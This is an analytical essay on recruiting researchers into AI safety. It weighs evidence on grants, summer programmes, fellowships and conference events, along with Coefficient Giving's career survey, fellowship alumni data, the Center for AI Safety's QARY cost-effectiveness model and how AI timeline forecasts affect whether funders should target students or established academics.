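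Hardly any funder pays scientists to change subject. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, could not name any grant for that purpose, because funders almost always expect new results and papers. Because switching fields is so difficult, scientists may stay in topics that are easy to fund but less useful than others they could study. UK AISI likewise refused to pay for training. The PIBBSS fellowship comes closer to the support Myers thought was missing, because it pays established academics while they learn a new field, although it also expects them to finish a project.

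The length of a grant may matter too. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) described hypothetical grants of random size and length to a nationally representative sample of academic researchers and asked how each would affect their plans. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. Researchers might behave differently with real grants.

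If the answers are right, a longer grant will not by itself persuade a postdoc to risk moving to a new field, because the postdoc will still need a job when it ends. Hobbhahn found that students were more open to AI safety than professors, so longer grants may be least helpful to the people most willing to change fields. A permanent post, or a fellowship with a realistic prospect of one, might help them more. For a tenured economist, the Alignment Project's recommended maximum grant length of two years may matter more than the size of the grant.

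### Staying in science and choosing a field

Undergraduates can change fields more easily than professors because they have not yet built a laboratory or a reputation. Most studies of undergraduate research measure whether students persist, meaning that they finish a science degree or go on to a scientific career. Organisers of AI safety programmes also need to know whether a summer influences which field a student chooses. A physics student who attends a safety programme and then takes a doctorate in astronomy would count as a success in a study of persistence, even though the programme has not produced a safety researcher.

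The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2017 in *Undergraduate Research Experiences for STEM Students*. Many students reported that research had increased their confidence and their interest in science. But most of the studies described participants or relied on their own accounts, and few could separate the effect of the experience from the enthusiasm of the students who signed up for it. The reviewers considered research on the subject to be at an early stage, but found better support for the conclusion that taking part helps students from under-represented groups stay in science.

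The ML Safety Scholars survey has the same weakness as most of the studies in that review. The review's conclusion about under-represented students is also of limited use to AI safety, because it applies to people at risk of leaving science, while many applicants to safety programmes already have strong academic records and plan to continue. The University of Southern California's AI safety research placements recruit from smaller colleges, so they are more likely to reach the kind of students the reviewers had in mind.

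Probably the best controlled study of summer programmes since then is of secondary school students. In *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022) used a lottery among applicants to three programmes at an elite American technical university. One lasted a week, another six weeks and the third, mostly online, six months. The researchers followed both winners and losers through university.

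Students who won a place were more likely to start university, stay there and graduate. They were also more likely to take a STEM degree, and the most intensive programme raised the share who did so within four years by about a third. The applicants must already have been interested in science, since they gave up part of their summer for it. People who apply to AI safety programmes must likewise already be interested in AI safety. A programme can therefore change what interested applicants do, even though the 2022 survey of existential risk fellows found no measurable rise in the fellows' commitment.

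Winners in the trial went to more selective universities, which fully accounted for their higher graduation rate. The increase in STEM degrees was larger than the change of university would predict, so the programmes probably also influenced what students chose to study.

But STEM is a broad field that schools and universities already teach. A pupil who leaves a summer programme wanting to be an engineer can apply for an engineering degree that autumn, while an undergraduate who leaves one wanting to work on alignment may find no course in it and no professor to supervise them. The participants were also about 17 and had not yet chosen a degree, whereas a third-year biology student who wanted to change fields would have to abandon their degree or wait for graduate school. Finally, some of the benefit came from getting into a better university, which a student already at Berkeley or Stanford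 cannot gain.

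## Comparing the formats: career surveys and a cost-effectiveness model

Nobody has yet been able to use a lottery or a cancelled meeting to compare conferences, grants and summer programmes within AI safety, so people in the field have relied on weaker methods. Some have looked at the careers of people who stayed in the field. The Center for AI Safety has tried to calculate how much research different programmes add per dollar.

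### What people in the field say influenced them

In 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff of safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. In one open-ended question, Coefficient Giving asked them to name the four most important influences on their career. Asya Bergal, whose team ran the survey, published the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The table shows some of the answers.

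| Influence | Share who named it | People |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk and reasoning | 11% | 37 |
| Redwood Research's training camps | 2% | 7 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |
| An online AI safety course | 2% | 5 |

Three in five respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Bergal concludes that such programmes have large and fairly predictable effects on careers, and that many people now taking research and policy jobs would do more good by starting new programmes.

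The survey has a serious selection bias, because everyone in it was already in the field or close to it. It missed students who went to a conference, lost interest and chose another career. It therefore measures the share of people in the field who credit a programme, but a funder needs to know what share of the people a programme reaches later join the field. Suppose that university groups had reached 5,000 students by 2023 and MATS had reached 50 people. The groups' 82 mentions would then represent fewer than 2% of their members, and MATS's six mentions would represent 12% of its participants, which would reverse their order in the table.

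The respondents also seem to have included few established academics. Bergal does not mention professors in ordinary university departments, so an influence that matters mainly to them, such as a research grant or a colleague in the same department, would rarely appear in the answers. PIBBSS's absence from the published list of common answers is weak evidence about its effect, because it had only 20 fellows in its first summer, and few of them would have been in the sample even if it had changed all their careers.

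Bergal also cautions that the team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that run these programmes, and that people answering a funder's questions may have thought first of what that funder supports. The answers also mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, when many people reached AI safety through effective altruism. Bergal thinks newcomers are now more likely to encounter AI safety directly.

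Bergal also asked several people, chosen to illustrate the survey's findings, how they had entered the field. Ryan Kidd of MATS was doing a physics PhD at the University of Queensland when he helped to run its effective altruism group. He ranks that group as his most important influence, followed by *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's future, and then Icecone, a 2022 workshop in Berkeley where he met leading researchers and funders. Icecone helped to recruit him, but the student group and the book had already prepared him for it.

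Marius Hobbhahn's account is more favourable to grants. In 2022 he received a personal grant to do safety research alongside his doctorate. He had worried about money and about giving up a stable career, and says that after the grant "there was no excuse anymore". The grant removed a financial obstacle, and he did not have to learn a new subject because he was already in machine learning.

Catherine Brewer, the former Cambridge fellow now at Coefficient Giving, thinks that friends in Oxford who cared about AI safety may have led her to take it seriously about six months sooner. A survey respondent could reasonably list such friends as a top influence, but speeding someone up by six months is a much smaller effect than being responsible for their whole career.

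These accounts also show why a funder should not add up the credit that different programmes receive. If Kidd would have stayed in physics had any one of the group, the book or the workshop been missing, a funder could correctly credit each with one additional researcher, but adding those credits together would count him three times.

### Where fellowship alumni went

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at fellows' jobs rather than asking for their opinions. He compiled 647 profiles of participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA and PIBBSS. His preliminary estimate is that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, and he notes that MATS had found a similar share among its own alumni.

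If that is right, most alumni have reached the third outcome level, but the estimate is rough. Clay produced it quickly with help from AI tools, and judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety. The estimate may also be too high, because he could include only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who has returned to biology has less reason to list a summer in AI safety than someone applying for AI safety jobs.

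Clay's dataset contains 31 people from PIBBSS, which had at least 50 alumni by the end of its third summer. If 25 of those 31 (about 80%) were still in AI safety, the share of all 50 could range from 50%, if everyone missing had left, to 88%, if everyone missing had stayed. The dataset also includes some current participants, who have not had time to leave.

"Working in AI safety" can also mean taking another training programme. Of the 84 ERA fellows Clay found, 17 (20%) did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 11% of people in the whole dataset. One commenter thought this reasonable, since changing career might take one person three months and another six. But it makes the 80% figure a weaker measure of how many people have finished their training. Clay also estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Anyone who thinks those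 companies are creating the danger might consider this a harmful result of the fellowships.

The dataset doesn't show how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. Clay calls this the "golden egg" and says that several people who run fellowships want an answer. He is looking for collaborators to work on it.

### How the Center for AI Safety counts research

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 model addresses the fourth outcome level directly, by comparing the research people would do with and without a programme. Its unit, the QARY, is one year of work by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their career, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). The model adjusts each year of a person's research for seven factors.

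| Factor | What counts as 1 | How other cases count |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2,000 hours of research a year | in proportion |
| Type of researcher | a research scientist | professor 10; engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | the average in machine learning research | in proportion |
| Relevance | adversarial robustness | from 0 to 100 or more |
| Productivity | the person's own peak | less early in a career |
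| Delay | research done today | 20% less for each year's delay |
| Staying in AI | certain to stay | the probability of staying |

The cost-effectiveness model multiplies the factors for each moment of the next 60 years and adds up the results. It then subtracts the total expected without the programme and divides the difference by the programme's cost.

The model's simplest example is a $100,000 programme for 100 machine learning researchers that raises the average relevance of their work to safety from 0 to 0.01. That could mean that everyone spends 1% of their time on adversarial robustness, or that one person switches to it completely and the other 99 change nothing. With every other factor set at 1, each researcher adds an average of 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs. The programme therefore adds 60 QARYs in total, or 600 per $1 million.

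This example does not discount later research. If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, 60 years of steady work are worth only about as much as 4.5 years of work done today. The same programme would then add 4.5 QARYs, or 45 per $1 million.

### A workshop and a party

The Center for AI Safety ran two events for researchers already attending NeurIPS. At the ML Safety Workshop, researchers submitted papers and others came to hear the talks. It cost about $110,000, nearly all of it for prizes, some of which went to authors who added an appendix analysing how their work related to existential risk. The ML Safety Social was an informal gathering that cost $5,200. The analysts counted anyone who stayed more than five minutes as an attendee.

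The analysts calculated the social's result in four steps. About 300 people adding 0.6 QARYs each, as in the simple example, gives 180. Some were professors, which raises the total to about 400. They also thought the event would raise the average relevance of attendees' research by about 0.05 instead of 0.01, which brings the total to 2,100. Allowing for delay, changes in productivity and people leaving AI then cuts the total to 150.

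The table compares both events with the analysts' figures for other programmes, including those in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
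| One scientist funded for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| A student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One PhD student funded for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |

All of these values are modelled. Nobody measured the research participants went on to do, and the analysts describe most of their assumptions as first guesses made after brief thought. The student group is a composite of several real ones, and the funded scientist and PhD student are hypothetical.

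The figures are also mostly about people who were already in machine learning or entering it. A funder can't use them to estimate how a similar event would affect topologists or economists, who would be making a bigger change of field and might be less likely to stay in AI.

The model can still show what such an event would have to achieve. Open Philanthropy gave $326,630 for the 2025 ILIAD conference. Suppose the conference led one mathematician, classed as a research scientist, to spend the rest of a long career on work as relevant as adversarial robustness. That would add at most 4.5 QARYs, or about 14 per $1 million, slightly below ML Safety Scholars. If the mathematician were classed as a professor, the figure would be about 140. If the mathematics were also ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, it would be about 1,400, several times the figure for the stipends. The conference's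 ranking therefore depends heavily on the weights chosen for the mathematician's seniority and the work's relevance.

### Where the numbers come from

Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, asked the analysts how they had estimated how many people the social and the workshop "converted". They replied that they had asked people with direct experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after, then weighted the answers by how relevant the centre considered each topic. Filan still could not tell why the people they asked believed what they did. He thought the method might help someone who wanted to turn intuitions into decisions, but was not obviously much use to anyone else.

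The analysts' partial defence was that they thought the programmes for professionals differed only about twofold in how much they shifted people's research, but about 20-fold in cost per participant. Uncertainty about the shift should therefore have little effect on which programme looks better. Filan pointed out that this holds only if the shifts are similar, and that one programme might have produced 100 times as many conversions as the other.

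The shift matters even more when comparing events with other formats. If the workshop changed later research by a tenth as much as the analysts assumed, it would add 330 QARYs per $1 million, about the same as the stipends. The assumption could easily be that far off, since the analysts say that plausible views about relevance could change the results a thousandfold.

Another reader went through the code for the social and was surprised to find it credited with about half a QARY per attendee, equivalent to half a year of an average scientist's research, at a cost of about $15 each. The assumed rise of 0.05 in average relevance is more plausible than it sounds, because it could come from one attendee in 200 moving permanently from irrelevant work to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. With about 300 people at the social, that would mean one or two of them. It is quite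 possible that one or two did change direction, but also quite possible that nobody did, which would reduce the benefit from 150 QARYs to zero.

The prizes make the workshop's effect harder to judge. Adding an appendix on existential risk may have led some authors to think seriously about the subject for the first time, but a researcher could also add one just to relabel an existing paper. The analysts did not expect the papers to be much more relevant than the authors' other work, so nearly all of the workshop's benefit comes from research the authors might do later. The analysts recommend that future evaluators compare participants' research records before and after an event with those of similar researchers who did not attend.

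The events also score higher because a professor counts for as much as ten research scientists or 100 PhD students. If everyone counted equally, the social's result would fall by more than half, to about 13,000 QARYs per $1 million, and the workshop's to about 1,600. Some extra weight is reasonable because professors direct other people's work, but they may also be harder to persuade, as Hobbhahn's conversations and Myers's estimates both suggest. Yet for the centre's Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition on finding hidden triggers in AI models, the analysts assumed that scientists, professors and PhD students would all shift 2% of their research.

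The stipends' modelled value depends on a different assumption, that a stipend greatly improves a student's chances of becoming a professional researcher. Their value rises almost fivefold once the analysts include this effect. The assumption may be true, but a funder would want to measure the effect rather than assume it. ML Safety Scholars does badly mainly because the analysts thought it made little difference to the topics its students would later work on. This fits the course's own survey, in which nine in ten graduates had encountered AI safety or effective altruism before they started.

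The funded scientist is a less neutral benchmark than it appears. The analysts assumed that the funder could find someone ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher and move them from irrelevant work to a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. On these assumptions, one year of the scientist's time is worth nearly 100 QARYs. With a scientist of average ability, the benchmark would drop from 170 to 17 QARYs per $1 million, just below the figure for the course.

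Funders also cannot scale up these programmes indefinitely. One million dollars would pay for about 190 socials, but there are only a few large AI conferences a year, and many of the same people attend them. The workshop also had diminishing returns. The analysts estimate that it would still have added 250 QARYs with $75,000 less in prizes, so the extra prize money added only 110, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average. ILIAD, a conference that offers travel help instead of prizes, might get a better return from its last dollar, but nobody has estimated it.

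### Students or established researchers

The stipends and the workshop differ by a factor of about ten in the final table. Before the analysts adjust for delay, productivity and people leaving AI, the factor is about 2.6. Most of the remaining difference comes from the 20% discount, because a student may need years of training before starting on a problem that a professor can take up next month.

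The analysts justify the discount by how research fields grow. A good researcher can do more to shape a field of three people than a field of 300, and they suggest that if work on interpretability had begun a year earlier, the field might now be 20% larger. They think a discount of 30% a year would also be plausible. Others believe that the most useful safety research will need more advanced AI systems or better theories, and that later work will be worth more. An undergraduate may need eight years to finish a doctorate. At the analysts' discount, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now. For someone who thinks research gains 20% in value every year, it is worth less than three months of research done then.

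In early 2025, *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* used a similar argument to advise student organisers to concentrate on graduate students, skilled researchers and professors. It argued that human alignment researchers will be largely obsolete once AI systems can do nearly every remote job, so recruiters should look for people who can contribute within two or three years. It suggested going to professors' office hours if they did not answer emails. It also suggested that technically skilled students who could not contribute to technical research in time might do better in AI governance.

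The post cited the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who at the time gave a 50% chance that this degree of automation would arrive by the end of 2027. He gave a 19% chance that it would arrive in 2025, but it did not.

One commenter objected that undergraduates would often be the better choice even with only two years left, because people with little experience had produced some of the best work in AI safety. The field is young enough that a newcomer does not have to master decades of earlier research, as a newcomer to physics does. Another argument for students is that they are easier to reach than the established researchers an organiser might turn to when time is short. *Is the time crunch for AI safety movement building now* points out that people early in their careers tend to have more free time and to be more open to new ideas.

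The disagreement is partly about how long students take, since those who work outside universities may not need a doctorate. In the discussion of Bergal's post, someone answered a question about timelines by saying that even some university students had begun useful work within a year of becoming involved. Adam Kaufman, for example, joined Harvard's AI safety group as a student and did MATS at Redwood Research. He then took time off from university and has worked at Redwood since. Bergal chose to profile him, so he was probably faster than most. One student-group organiser estimates that a very junior student still takes at least three years to get a job at an organisation that does good research.

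Forecasts of AI progress vary just as widely. One commenter on Bergal's post expected AI to surpass the best human experts in 2028. As of July 2026, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast among superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, was 2047, assuming general AI arrives this century. These forecasts use different definitions, and none is a forecast of when human safety research will become useless.

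Someone who treats them as such a date can add them to the 20% discount. The table gives the value of later human research as a share of its value today. For simplicity, it assumes that AI has the same chance of taking over safety research each year, and a 50% chance of having done so by the date shown.

| Even chance that AI has taken over by | Research done in one year | Research done in eight years |
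|---|---|---|
| No such date | 80% | 17% |
| 2047 | 77% | 13% |
| 2032 | 71% | 7% |
| 2028 | 57% | 1% |

The choice of forecast changes the model's estimate more than tenfold for a student who needs eight years before starting work, but it hardly matters for one who needs a single year, unless AI takes over very soon. A funder with short timelines therefore has good reason to avoid undergraduates who plan to take a doctorate first, but much less reason to avoid those who could start work next summer.

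Automation also affects people before it replaces them. At the end of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills that AI safety organisations need. Many talented junior people were entering the field, but too few senior researchers could supervise them, so even organisations with money to spend hired only people who needed little help. AI tools had raised the standard further. Experienced engineers noticed and corrected badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accepted it. The organisations expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years and to value research judgement more.

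Most of the technical organisations also expected "connectors", people who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. Kidd hoped PIBBSS would find such people. This expected demand favours established scientists from other fields, who may bring a theory nobody in AI safety has tried. But a senior physicist has little experience of judging problems in alignment, and may at first need supervision from the same few people who are too busy to train students.

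These were impressions from interviews, and MATS chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 hiring predictions had turned out, the reply was that nobody had formally checked, but they seemed directionally right.

One commenter on Bergal's post went further, predicting that perhaps half the people who start seriously studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' research ability. Others replied that newcomers can use the same systems to learn faster, and that little of the good that people in AI safety do comes from their research. They may do more by helping governments and the public understand the risks. The QARY leaves this out because it counts only research. If these critics are right, a law professor such as Gabriel Weil, who works on how courts could hold AI companies responsible, may be a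 better recruit than his publications suggest.

Established academics also need time before they can contribute. At the analysts' 20% annual discount rate, research by a physicist who needs two years to learn enough about alignment would be worth 64% as much as the same research done today, compared with 51% for a student who needs three years. This difference is small, so a funder should care more about how likely each is to change direction and whether the physicist will go on to train students.
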